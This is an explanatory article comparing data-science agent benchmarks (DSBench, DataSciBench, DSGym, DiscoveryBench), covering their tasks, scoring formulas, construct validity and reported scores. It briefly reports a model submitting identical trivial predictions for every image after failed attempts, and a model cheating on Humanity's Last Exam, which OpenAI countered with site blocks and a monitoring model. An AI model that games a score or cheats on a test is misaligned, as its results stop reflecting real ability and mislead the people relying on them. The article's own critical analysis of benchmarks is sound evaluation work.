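# Benchmarks for data-science and hypothesis-generation agents: what DSBench, DataSciBench, DSGym and DiscoveryBench measure and where they disagree

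## What is a data-science agent, and how is one tested?

A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code on data files, over several steps, to answer a question or build a predictive model. A user might give it a sales spreadsheet and ask which region grew fastest, or a table of past loans and ask which new borrowers are likely to default. The agent has to open the files, work out what the columns mean, compute an answer, check it, and often try again.

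Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Four often come up in discussions of how well agents analyse data. *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) turns the findings of published papers into tasks. *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on contests in financial modelling and machine learning. *DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents instructions with several parts and uses programs to check the files they produce. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent, brings several older benchmarks into one system and adds new tasks.

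The predecessor of all four, *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), tested models on smaller tasks. It contains 1,000 problems made from 451 questions on the programming forum StackOverflow. In each problem, a model had to fill in a missing piece of Python code, which averaged 3.6 lines in the reference solutions. Later benchmarks moved to whole tasks because, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) objected in *InfiAgent-DABench*, completing a snippet does not require planning an analysis or debugging one's own code.

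### One task from start to finish

Hu and colleagues published DAEval, a set of 257 questions about 52 data files. DSGym now includes a cleaned version of it. One file, test_ave.csv, lists Titanic passengers with details such as their age, sex, cabin class and fare. (A CSV file is a plain-text table with commas between the columns.) One question is "Calculate the mean fare paid by the passengers." A question like this is called a file-grounded task because it comes with data files the agent is meant to use.

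A constraint and a format rule follow the question. The constraint requires the agent to calculate the mean with a standard Python function and round it to two decimal places. The format rule requires it to write the number in brackets after the label mean_fare. Hu and colleagues added such rules to every question so that each would have a single correct answer that a program could check.

A sensible agent first loads the file and prints the first rows, which reveals a column named Fare. It then computes the mean of that column, prints it and reports the number. Hu and colleagues show a real run on a similar task by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The task was to find the average number of lines of dialogue per scene in a file of script text. GPT-4 wrote a short plan, loaded the file, looked at the first rows, counted the lines in each scene and averaged the counts. The code printed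 6.018867924528302, and GPT-4 answered "approximately 6.02".

In that run, the model only produced text, some of it plans and some of it code. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompt, its tools and the loop of action and feedback. Here it extracted the code from the model's text, sent it to be executed, added the printed output to the conversation and repeated this until the model wrote a final answer. This loop, in which a model alternates between a written thought and an action, is called ReAct.

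Scaffolds affect scores considerably. GPT-4 answered 78.99% of the DAEval questions correctly with the scaffold that Hu and colleagues built. The same version of GPT-4 scored 71.48% with AutoGen, a scaffold in which several copies of a model converse, and 47.52% with XAgent. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even where a leaderboard lists only the model.

A test also needs an execution environment, where the agent's code runs. In DSGym, Nie and colleagues start each attempt in a new container, a sealed-off virtual workspace with its own files, so nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The container runs a Python session that keeps its variables between steps, so the agent need not reload the data each time. The agent can read the data files but cannot change them, and it saves its own work in a separate folder. A separate process scores the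 submitted answer, which keeps the agent away from the scoring code.

The environment can also limit what the agent can do. In a contest about locating cars in street photographs, GPT-5.1 tried to load an image-processing library that the container did not have. After two simpler ideas failed, it submitted the same eleven cars for every picture. Nie and colleagues classify this failure as an environment restriction, but they also read it as a sign that agents settle for easy solutions. The score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

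The benchmark's reference answer for the fare is 34.65. The reference answers first came from a commercial data-analysis agent made by OpenAI. Hu and colleagues sent it each question three times, kept the answer only if all three replies agreed, and then had human experts review the result.

A short program then finds the number in the reply and compares it with the key. The match must be exact, so if the key is 34.65, an answer of 34.66 earns no point. If a question has several parts, every part must match. Many models laid out their answers incorrectly, so Hu and colleagues added a step in which a second model, GPT-3.5, rewrites each reply in the required form. This step raised the score of the small open model Mistral-7B from 6.23% to 38.67%, recovering about a third of the points it had missed. GPT-4's score rose much less, from 72.76% to 78.99%.

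Exact matching works here because the answer is a number. For free-text answers, many benchmarks use an automatic judge, a language model that decides whether, or how closely, an answer matches the reference answer. Hu and colleagues first tried this by having GPT-4 and human experts grade answers to 119 open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 3. The two gave the same grade only about 67% of the time, so Hu and colleagues settled on questions with a fixed answer. That figure is for a 2023 model and counts even grades one point apart as disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do the simpler task of marking answers right or wrong.

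### Three kinds of task

The fare question is an analysis question, in which the agent works on the data and returns a short answer, such as a number, a name or a choice from a list. Such questions can be far harder than computing a mean. In one of the biology questions that Nie and colleagues wrote for DSGym, the agent must group genes by how closely their activity rises and falls together and report the size of the largest group. The reference answer is 19, a single number as in the fare question, and the scoring is the same.

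In a predictive modelling task, the agent receives training data, which includes the outcomes, and test data, which omits them. It builds a model from the training data and returns a file with one prediction for each row of the test data. The benchmark then scores the predictions against the held-out outcomes. In one such task in DSGym, again about the Titanic, the agent predicts who survived. The task is a well-known beginners' contest from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

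Predictions here can be better or worse, but there is no single right answer. The raw score also has to be compared with something, since an average error of 0.3 may be excellent in one contest and very poor in another. *DSBench* measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the best known result the agent closes, while DSGym ranks the agent against the people who entered the contest. Both also record how often the agent submits a usable file, which is a much easier test and one that the example of the eleven identical cars passed.

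These two kinds differ in the form of the answer and how it is scored, not in the technique the agent uses. One DAEval question about the same Titanic file requires the agent to fit a regression for survival, using a prescribed data split and random seed, and report the accuracy. This is an analysis question, even though it involves building a predictive model, because the reported accuracy is checked against the answer key, which gives 0.78. An agent that ignored the instructions, built a better model and truthfully reported 0.83 would get no credit.

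Discovery tasks are the third kind, and of the four benchmarks only *DiscoveryBench* has them. The answer is a sentence that the data can support or fail to support. In one task, the agent has to find out how socioeconomic status affects college degree completion for women compared with men. According to the reference answer, the effect is larger for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). An answer that higher status helps both groups may well be true, but it misses the comparison. An automatic judge therefore breaks both the agent's answer and the reference answer down into a context (for whom or where the claim holds), the variables involved and the relationship between them, and the benchmark scores their agreement from 0 to 100.

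DataSciBench does not fit neatly into this scheme because it mixes the first two kinds of task and adds visualisation, which DSGym leaves out. A single prompt may ask for cleaning, statistics, a plot and a predictive model in sequence, and Zhang and colleagues check the resulting files piece by piece.

| | *DiscoveryBench* | *DSBench* | DataSciBench | DSGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2024 | September 2024 | February 2025 | January 2026 |
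| Makers | Allen Institute for AI, OpenLocus, University of Massachusetts Amherst | University of Texas at Dallas, Tencent AI Lab, University of Southern California | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI, UC Berkeley, Caltech | Stanford, Together AI, Duke, Harvard |
| Number of tasks | 264 real, 903 synthetic | 466 analysis, 74 modelling | 222 prompts with 519 test cases | 972 analysis, 114 prediction |
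| Source of tasks | More than 20 published papers; language models for the synthetic tasks | ModelOff (a financial-modelling contest) and Kaggle | An older coding benchmark, users' prompts from a coding platform, prompts by the makers and by language models | Older benchmarks, biology papers, Kaggle |
| Form of answer | A sentence stating a hypothesis | Multiple choice or fill-in; a file of predictions | Output files, including plots | A short exact answer; a file of predictions |
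| Scoring method | Automatic judge, match from 0 to 100 | Automatic judge for analysis; success rate and relative performance gap for modelling | Programmed checks giving a completion rate and a success rate; a judge model for plots | Exact match with slight numerical tolerance; standing on the Kaggle leaderboard |

### Construct validity and comparability

If the agent answers 34.65 and gets its point, we learn only that it produced the right number. People who cite benchmark scores want to claim that the agent can analyse data. That claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers used it to judge tests of things that can't be observed directly, such as personality.

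*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In its example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer. For DAEval, the phenomenon would be skill at data analysis, the task a question with a CSV file, and the metric again an exact match.

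Each link can fail on its own. Mistral-7B's trouble with layout is a failure of the metric, because the score drops for a reason unrelated to the phenomenon. The task fails if a model can get the answer without analysing anything, for instance because it saw the dataset in training. This is a concern for file-grounded tasks, since Nie and colleagues found that models answer a fair share of them correctly without the files. Even a perfectly scored question about a mean tests only a small part of what an analyst does, so a high score on many such questions does not guarantee good performance on messier work.

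Benchmark makers often leave these links untested. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These statistical checks matter when a test set is small. DSGym's biology suite has 90 questions, so one question changes the score by 1.1 points, and a lead of two or three points over another model may be luck.

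One way to check construct validity is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from a 1955 paper by psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the four benchmarks all measure skill at data analysis, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others.

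Nie and colleagues argue that scores from different data-science benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in task format, scoring and execution environment. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 34.12% of the analysis questions in DSBench correctly when run with AutoGen. Zhang and colleagues report that it earned 68.44% of the possible points on DataSciBench. On the real tasks of DiscoveryBench, using a scaffold that writes all its code in one go, it scored 15.5, which is an average degree of match between sentences. Because the three scores measure different things, the differences between them are not meaningful.

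Running benchmarks in a common system removes some of these differences, but the tasks still differ in difficulty. Within DSGym, with the same scaffold and scoring rule, GPT-4o scored 92.26% on the cleaned DAEval questions and 7.41% on the hard portion of DABStep, a set of financial questions that take many steps. Rankings are easier to compare than scores because they don't need a common unit. A model can score 34 on one benchmark and 68 on another even if both benchmarks rank a dozen models in the same order. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, either the benchmarks measure different abilities or something other than ability affects the scores on at least one of them.

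## What does DSBench ask agents to do, and how does it score them?

DSBench has two parts, 466 analysis questions and 74 modelling tasks, which are scored separately. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Jing and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks were too simple to resemble real work, so they looked for tasks with long descriptions, background material that includes images, large data files and several tables that the agent has to combine.

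### Questions from a financial-modelling contest

The analysis questions come from ModelOff, a contest in which people solved business and finance problems in Excel. Jing and colleagues took 38 of its challenges, which date from 2012 to 2017. Each challenge includes a description of a situation, the data and about twelve questions on average. Some questions are multiple choice, and the rest require the agent to fill in the answer without a list of options.

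One challenge concerns an election in the invented country of Excelstan. Each district covers a range of codes, and each voter has a code that shows which district they belong to. To find the number of voters in a district, an analyst has to count the voters whose codes fall within its range. GPT-4o counted the codes in the range instead. For example, if a district covers codes 101 to 200 and 340 voters have codes in that range, the right answer is 340, but GPT-4o's method gives 100.

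Code that makes this mistake runs without an error and prints a believable number, so the scaffold's feedback gives the model no reason to recheck its work. The model goes wrong when it translates the wording of the case into a quantity to compute. A question about the mean fare of Titanic passengers hardly tests that step, because the file has a column called Fare. In the Excelstan case, no column holds the answer, and the agent has to work out from the description how the codes, districts and voters relate.

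GPT-4o marks each reply right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. Only the final answer counts, so an agent that models the whole case correctly but makes a mistake in the last cell gets nothing for that question. A correct number gets full credit even if the calculation behind it was muddled.

In a finance job, the spreadsheet usually matters as well as the final answer, because colleagues have to check and reuse it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an internal test that uses the tasks of a first- to third-year investment-banking analyst, such as linking a large company's three financial statements in one model. Graders apply hundreds of criteria to each task, covering both correctness and the use of formulas. DSBench uses similar subject matter but checks only the final answers.

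### Kaggle competitions with a new test set

Kaggle ranks entries using official test data whose outcomes it does not release, so Jing and colleagues could not use that data to score an agent. Instead, they split each competition's training data, for which the correct outcomes are available. The agent trains on 80% of the data and predicts the outcomes for the other 20%.

This makes scoring possible but changes the task slightly. The agent has a fifth less training data than the original entrants had, which should make the task a little harder. But the new split may also make it easier. Contest organisers often take the test data from a later period than the training data, or from different customers, to check that a model works on new cases. If the new split is random, its test rows resemble the training rows more closely than the official ones did in such contests, which makes them easier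 to predict.

The split also makes the answers easier to leak, because they sit in a file that Kaggle gave to every entrant. A language model's training data may include that file or a past entrant's published solution. Nie and colleagues instead limited DSGym's hard prediction tasks to competitions that still accept submissions, so Kaggle itself can score the predictions. They also favoured newer contests, the oldest from 2017 and several from 2024 and 2025, to reduce the chance that a model was trained on the solutions. However, a competition drops out of the benchmark if Kaggle stops accepting entries.

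### The relative performance gap

The competitions use different measures. Some use accuracy, where higher is better, and others use an error, where lower is better and the units depend on the data. DSBench puts them on one scale with the relative performance gap, or RPG. For each competition it takes the agent's result (p), the result of a baseline (b) and the best known result (g). The score is

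RPG = (1/N) × Σ max((p − b) / (g − b), 0)

where N is the number of competitions and the sum runs over all of them. People usually multiply the result by 100 and quote it as a percentage.

Suppose the measure is accuracy, the baseline scores 0.50, the best known result is 0.90 and the agent reaches 0.80. The agent has improved on the baseline by 0.30 out of a possible 0.40, so it gets 0.75. If the measure is instead an error, with a baseline of 10, a best known result of 4 and an agent at 7, the score is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = −3 / −6 = 0.5. The minus signs cancel, so the same formula works whether higher or lower values are better.

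An agent that does worse than the baseline scores zero, because of the max in the formula. In the first example, an accuracy of 0.40 would otherwise score −0.25. This rule keeps one very bad result from canceling out good results elsewhere, but it also hides how bad that result was. Suppose one agent covers half the distance from the baseline to the best known result in each of two competitions, while another matches the best known result in the first and lands far below the baseline in the second. Both have an RPG of 50, but someone relying on the predictions would probably prefer the first agent.

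The score has no corresponding upper limit. In the first example, an agent with an accuracy of 0.92 would score 1.05. Scores can be much higher when the baseline and the best known result are close together. With a baseline of 0.50 and a best known result of 0.52, an agent at 0.56 scores 3. In a set of 74 competitions, that single result adds about 4.1 points to the overall RPG, whereas matching the best known result adds about 1.4.

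This sensitivity matters because p and g may come from different test data. *DSBench* defines g as the best known performance in the competition, which most likely means the top score on Kaggle's leaderboard. Leaderboard scores come from the official test set, while the agent's score comes from the new 20% split. Suppose the new split is slightly easier, so that the winning model, which scored 0.90 on the official data, would score 0.92 on it. An agent exactly as good as the winner would then get 1.05 with a baseline of 0.50, or 1.4 with a baseline of 0.85. Fixing this would require rerunning each winning solution on the new split. Where g comes from a leaderboard, I would read an RPG of 75 only as a rough position between a weak result and a strong one, not as three quarters of the winner's improvement.

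An agent that produces no usable file for a competition has no p to enter in the formula. Because the formula averages over all the competitions, such a failure presumably counts as zero. If an agent submits usable files in 60 of 74 competitions and covers half the distance in each of those, its RPG is 40.5 with failures counted as zeros and 50 with failures left out. If failures count as zeros, a low RPG can result from poor models or missing files, and a reader needs the valid submission rate to tell which.

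Another objection is that RPG's scale is linear. In the error example, it gives equal credit for a fall from 10 to 7 and a fall from 7 to 4, although the first cuts the error by 30% and the second by 43%. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, proposes scoring such tasks by the logarithm of a ratio, with limits at the ends and dated reference results. On a plain logarithmic scale with the same three numbers, the agent would get ln(10/7) / ln(10/4), or about 0.39 instead of 0.5. The dates are useful because records get beaten, and an RPG of 90 against the 2024 record may be much less impressive against a later one.

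### Results in 2024

GPT-4o with AutoGen had the best result on analysis, with 159 of the 466 questions correct (34.12%). For modelling, the abstract of *DSBench* gives the best agent an RPG of 34.74%, but the results table gives AutoGen with GPT-4 an RPG of 45.52. The most likely explanation is that the abstract reports the modelling score of the agent that did best on analysis. Either way, the 2024 record for modelling is 45.52, nearly 11 points above the abstract's figure.

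People scored 64.06% on analysis and 65.02 on modelling, about 30 and 20 points ahead of the agents of 2024. These human scores come from samples of 10 of the 38 analysis challenges and 22 of the 74 modelling competitions. At an average of about twelve questions per challenge, the analysis score covers roughly 120 questions. Its margin of error from chance alone is about 9 points either way, and probably more, because people tend to get questions about the same case right or wrong together. The score is precise enough to show that people were well ahead of those agents, but too imprecise for judging agents that come close to it.

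### Why accuracy fell on later questions

Accuracy fell from between 62% and 67% on questions from the 2012 and 2013 challenges to between 13% and 18% on those from 2014 to 2017. Jing and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions. This is plausible, since the organizers of a contest with returning entrants have reason to make it harder.

However, accuracy drops by more than 40 points between 2013 and 2014 and then stays within a 5-point range for four years. If the questions had become a little harder each year, accuracy should have declined gradually. The single drop suggests that something about the challenges changed around 2014. The cases may have become longer or the workbooks more complex, which would support a modified version of Jing and colleagues' explanation. The form of the questions may also have changed.

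Suppose the earlier questions were mostly multiple choice and the later ones mostly fill-in. A model that can truly solve 15% of the questions would score about 36% if each had four options and it guessed the rest, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.3625. Lucky guesses could therefore account for about 21 points of the drop, which is less than half of it. Options also let a model try again when its computed answer isn't listed, and rule out answers of the wrong size. Format could therefore explain more than 21 points, but these other effects would have to be large for it to explain the whole drop.

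Contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions and answers in training, would also favour older questions if they had been copied more often. But even the 2017 questions were about six years old when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model could have seen all of them. The usual test for contamination compares questions published before and after a model's training data ends, and DSBench has no questions from after that date. Slow copying would also tend to produce a gradual decline in accuracy from older to newer questions. It could produce a sudden drop only if, say, the solutions to the first two contests had been posted widely and the later ones had not.

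Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. First, we could withhold the workbooks. If a model still answers many of the 2012 and 2013 questions correctly, memory or guessing from the options explains some of its correct answers. Second, we could compare people's results by year. If their scores also fall sharply in 2014, the questions are harder in the ordinary sense. However, ten challenges spread over six years are too few for that comparison. From the way the scores fall, I suspect that the later challenges are a different kind of task and that difficulty and format changed together.

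### Scores after 2024 and the human baseline

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines a language model with a web browser, a terminal and its own virtual computer. OpenAI reported that it surpassed human performance on DSBench "by a significant margin". *ChatGPT’s new AI agent can browse the web and create PowerPoint slideshows*, an Ars Technica article about the launch, reports that the agent scored 89.9% on analysis and 85.5% on modelling, compared with 64.1% and 65.0% for humans. The human scores are rounded from the 2024 DSBench paper.

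The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity* also reports a modelling score of 77.1 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. If that is right, o3 had already passed the human score. However, the article is unreliable. It attributes the 2024 score of 45.5 to AutoGen with GPT-4o, while the paper lists GPT-4, and it swaps the human and agent results on another benchmark, SpreadsheetBench.

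| | Analysis (% correct) | Modelling (RPG) |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in 2024 | 34.12 (AutoGen with GPT-4o) | 45.52 (AutoGen with GPT-4) |
| People (samples) | 64.06 | 65.02 |
| o3, as The Day After AI gives it | not given | 77.1 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 89.9 | 85.5 |

On the reported figures, an agent has passed the human baseline by about 26 points on analysis and 20 on modeling. The lead on analysis is too large for chance in the human sample to explain, but the people and the agent did not necessarily face the same questions. If OpenAI ran all 466 analysis questions, the agent got about 47 wrong. If all 47 were in the ten challenges that people attempted, the agent would score about 62% on those, slightly below the people. But it would also need a perfect score on the other 28 challenges, which is very unlikely. Even if half of its mistakes were in the human sample, it would score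 about 80% there. I think the lead on analysis is real, although its size is uncertain.

The agent's lead in modelling is harder to interpret. The human figure covers 22 competitions, and because RPG has no ceiling, a few contests with a narrow gap could raise the agent's average considerably. Where the best known result is a Kaggle winner's, the score of 100 is also a human result. An RPG of 85.5 therefore means that the agent beat the people in the sample but on average fell short of the best competitors. A data-science team deciding whether to hand over a modelling project would want to know whether its own staff are closer to the people in the sample or to the best competitors.

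ChatGPT agent can search the web, and both the Kaggle training files and the contest material that Jing and colleagues collected were available online. To limit cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, OpenAI blocked websites on which it had seen the model cheat and used a second model to look for suspicious behaviour in every attempt. OpenAI describes no such precautions for DSBench and does not state whether the agent could browse during the test. The DSBench result therefore has less protection against leaked answers than the result on Humanity's Last Exam, though this is not evidence that the agent cheated.

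A lead over people on one benchmark implies little about a related skill. In one announcement, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored far above people at answering questions about financial cases but far below them on SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets from real-world scenarios. With direct access to the Excel files, the agent scored 45.54% on SpreadsheetBench, while people scored 71.33%.

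The high-scoring agent made only 47 mistakes in total. If at least half of the 466 questions date from 2014 or later, it must have answered at least 80% of those later questions correctly, whereas GPT-4o's generation of models answered less than a fifth correctly. Whether the later questions' difficulty or their format caused the low scores in 2024, it was no longer much of an obstacle a year later.

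Besides using general-purpose models with large budgets, researchers improved results by training a model specifically to work with data. In *DeepAnalyze*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this with a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first trained it on reasoning, reading tables and writing code as separate skills. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. On tasks with a reference answer, half of the reward depended on the answer and half on the quality of the steps that led to it, and an attempt in the wrong format received −1. They report that the model outperformed most advanced proprietary models across 12 benchmarks, including DSBench. The 2024 agents on DSBench relied on prompts and a scaffold such as AutoGen to organise their work, so some of their weakness may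 have come from a lack of training on this kind of task.

There seem to be no published DSBench scores from 2026, and the project page still shows only the original results, but other tests give some idea of progress since then. Plotly, a company that sells data-analysis software, tests models on its own 43-task exam. Its *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, updated in November 2026, reports that no model earned an A until July 2026 and that four models now pass all 43 tasks. The exam is small and run by a vendor, but its results, like the ChatGPT agent result, suggest that current models can do most well-defined analysis tasks of moderate size.

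A benchmark also becomes less useful for telling the best agents apart when they score around 90%. Hu examined this problem by rescoring released runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test that marks each task as passed or failed, the differences between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the tests. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests with a numerical score, the top ten agents tied when Hu graded them only on whether they beat the median human, but the contest scores separated them. The analysis half of DSBench is also marked pass or fail, and with 47 questions left to answer correctly, a gap of a few points between two strong agents would mean little. RPG distinguishes strong agents better because they can still raise their scores after passing the human sample.

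Harder data work still distinguishes between current models. *Argo-Bench* (2026) gives agents a food-delivery company's simulated data warehouse, with 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. The best of 14 models solved 34.8% of the tasks. In some of the most instructive failures, agents carefully analyzed the wrong quantity, as GPT-4o did in Excelstan.

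## What does DataSciBench check, and what goes into its score?

Unlike DSBench, DataSciBench gives partial credit for a partly correct analysis. Its tasks require output files, such as a cleaned table, a chart or a trained model, and short programs each check one property of a file.

Zhang and colleagues adapted 167 of DataSciBench's 222 prompts from BigCodeBench, a general coding test in which a model completes a Python function that calls common libraries. They rewrote each task so that it produces a file. In one original task, the model writes a function that draws a scatter plot, highlights one point and returns the plot as a Python object. In the adapted version, the model reads the points from data.csv and saves the plot as scatter_plot.png.

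The other 55 prompts come from users of a coding platform, the benchmark's developers and language models, and some are far longer. One has six steps for analysing a database of terrorist attacks, from loading and cleaning the data to charting and clustering it, and specifies an output file for each step. Another requires the agent to build a neural network that recognises the intentions of aircraft formations and to produce nine output files in the process.

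Zhang and colleagues sort the work into six types: cleaning, exploration and statistics, visualisation, predictive modelling, data mining, and interpretation and reporting. One prompt can combine several of them. The benchmark has 519 test cases, or about 2.3 per prompt.

### From a prompt to a pass or fail

Zhang and colleagues call their checking scheme Task-Function-Code. One of their examples uses a chemical analysis of Italian wines. The model has to plot the wine types against the other attributes in a stacked bar chart, save the chart as stacked_bar_chart.png, and save the processed data as processed_data.csv.

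GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first reads the prompt and picks a type of work to check, in this case cleaning (the task). It then chooses a quantity that shows whether the agent did the work, here the share of cells that are filled in (the function). Finally, it writes a few lines of Python that compute this share for the agent's file and for a reference file (the code). A rule turns the result into a pass or a fail, and for this function the two shares must be equal to pass. Suppose the reference file has 1,400 cells and no gaps. An agent's file of the same size with 14 empty cells has a share of 0.99 and fails. A file with no empty cells passes even if its numbers are wrong.

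GPT-4o-mini proposed many functions for checking outputs, which Zhang and colleagues merged into 25. Language models also produced the reference files, which people checked. One of the simplest functions, visualisation completeness, tests only whether the expected image file exists, so a blank image with the right name passes.

Other functions compare a number with a threshold. For clustering tasks, DataSciBench uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, with a threshold of 0.5. Each data point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. If b is 5, the silhouette is 0.6 when a is 2 and 0.4 when a is 3. The score is the average silhouette over all points.

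A fixed threshold is a crude standard because the silhouette score depends on the data as well as the method. If the data contain no clearly separated groups, the best possible clustering may score 0.4 and fail. The 0.9 accuracy threshold for predictive models has the same weakness. If 95% of borrowers repay their loans, a useless model that predicts repayment for everyone passes with an accuracy of 0.95. On noisier data, an excellent model may not reach 0.9. DSBench's relative performance gap avoids this problem.

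### Completion rate and success rate

The completion rate is the share of possible points that the agent earns over all checked steps. A step earns 0 points if its output is missing or wrong, 1 if the code succeeds but the result does not fully comply with the requirements, and 2 if it complies. For a task with T steps,

completion rate = (sum of the step scores) / (2 × T)

An agent that scores 2, 1 and 0 on three steps has earned 3 of 6 points, or 50%.

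The success rate is stricter, since a run counts only if it passes every check. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, took the share of runs that passed, and averaged these shares over the prompts. For the BigCodeBench prompts, they instead judged success by comparing the output of the agent's function with that of the reference function, so an agent can succeed on such a prompt and still lose points for its files.

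The two rates seem inconsistent even on the other 55 prompts, where GPT-4o's success rate was 19.82% and its completion rate only 17.89%. A run that passes every check should earn all its points, so the completion rate would be at least as high as the success rate if every prompt counted equally. The completion rate probably pools the steps of all prompts, so prompts with more steps count for more. If an agent passes a prompt with one check and fails all five checks of another, its success rate is 50%, but it earns only 2 of 12 points, or 17%.

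### Taking the final score apart

The final score combines eight numbers. The completion rate has a weight of 0.65, and the success rate, five scores for particular functions and a score for plot quality have a weight of 0.05 each.

Of the five function scores, two cover visualisation and the other three cover cleaning, exploration and predictive modelling. Data mining and reporting have no function score of their own, so they affect the total only through the completion and success rates.

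GPT-4o-mini also judges the plots, viewing the agent's chart and the reference chart side by side. According to the judge's instructions in the appendix, the agent's chart is scored from 0 to 5, with one point each for matching the reference's data, axes, graphical elements, legend and annotations, and layout. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a point because it had written the sales figure on each bar and the reference chart had not.

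GPT-4o's published results give the following sum:

| Component | GPT-4o's result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 68.44 | 0.65 | 44.49 |
| Success rate | 66.31 | 0.05 | 3.32 |
| Data quality after cleaning | 75.93 | 0.05 | 3.80 |
| Plot validity | 56.14 | 0.05 | 2.81 |
| Data accuracy in exploration | 69.33 | 0.05 | 3.47 |
| Visualisation completeness (the file exists) | 71.35 | 0.05 | 3.57 |
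| Model accuracy | 57.67 | 0.05 | 2.88 |
| Image judge's mark | 3.91 out of 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Before rounding, the points add up to 64.52, which matches the published score of 64.51 apart from rounding. They match only if the image mark is left as 3.91 instead of being converted to a percentage like the other seven numbers. As a percentage, the mark would be 78.2 and would add 3.91 points, bringing the total to 68.23. The scores of DeepSeek-Coder-33B and o1-mini also match only with the unconverted mark.

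This looks like an oversight, and it means the judged quality of the plots barely affects the score. GPT-4o's charts earned 0.2 points out of 100, and perfect charts would have earned 0.25. The check that an image file exists is worth up to 5 points. An agent with perfect results on everything would score 95.25.

Even with the mark converted, the completion rate would dominate. It supplies more than two thirds of GPT-4o's score, and the five function scores mostly count the same kind of checks again. In a revised version of the paper, published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the computational-linguistics conference ACL, Zhang and colleagues argue that the completion rate deserves its heavy weight because later results are meaningless if the agent has not completed the core steps. When they tried three other sets of weights, the model rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at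 least 0.97 (where 1 means the same order), and GPT-4o stayed first.

Those correlations are reassuring about the broad order, but they cover 26 models with scores from 1.33 to 64.51, and almost any sensible weighting will put the strong models above the ones that barely work. Individual models can still move several places when the weights change. GLM-4.6, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has a success rate of 66.22%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 66.31%. But its completion rate is only 44.46%, so its final score is 45.94 and it ranks ninth. It would rank about fourth under one of the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tried, which puts half the weight on the success rate and 30% on the completion rate. A user who needs the whole job done would care more about the success rate, on which GLM-4.6 comes second.

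### Results in 2025

In the original February 2025 paper, GPT-4o had the highest score of 23 models. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open model trained mainly on code, came second with 56.76, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with 54.65. The appendix scores the two sources of prompts separately, and the results look considerably different when split this way.

| Model | All 222 prompts | 167 BigCodeBench prompts | 55 other prompts |
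|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.51 | 81.81 | 24.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56.76 | 73.11 | 18.49 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.65 | 68.14 | 24.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.18 | 67.49 | 24.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.29 | 68.08 | 15.19 |
| o1-mini | 38.78 | 47.77 | 19.41 |

(The image judge marked only the 55 other prompts. The published scores on the BigCodeBench prompts come out right if the judge's weight goes to the completion rate instead, which makes them slightly higher than the main formula would.)

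GPT-4o did well on the short tasks adapted from BigCodeBench, a coding test, but failed most of the longer ones, so its overall score of 64.51 doesn't describe its performance on either group. Its lead also depends on the short tasks, since it is level with GPT-4-Turbo and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini on the other 55 prompts. DeepSeek-Coder-33B beats GPT-4-Turbo overall only because of the BigCodeBench prompts. On the other 55, it scores almost 6 points lower than GPT-4-Turbo and falls behind o1-mini.

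Zhang and colleagues also grouped the prompts by difficulty, with 167 easy, 30 medium and 25 hard, and described GPT-4o and three other models as consistent across the levels. Their own figures seem to contradict this. GPT-4o's completion rate was 85.09% on the BigCodeBench prompts, which belong to the easy group, and 17.89% on the others. The models' average completion rate falls from 37.76% on easy prompts to 6.56% on medium and 3.83% on hard ones.

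Some of the lowest scores mainly reflect trouble with the scaffold. CodeLlama-34B, an open coding model from Meta, scored 1.33, while its smaller 13B version scored 12.64. The scaffold needed a plan in JSON, a structured text format, before any analysis could begin. In a printed example, the 34B model didn't write the plan and instead wrote Python code that called a function named generate_plan. In the revised paper's error count for nine prompts, CodeLlama-7B failed all nine, six because of the output format. Like Mistral-7B's badly formatted answers on DAEval, such scores are poor evidence of a model's ability to analyse data.

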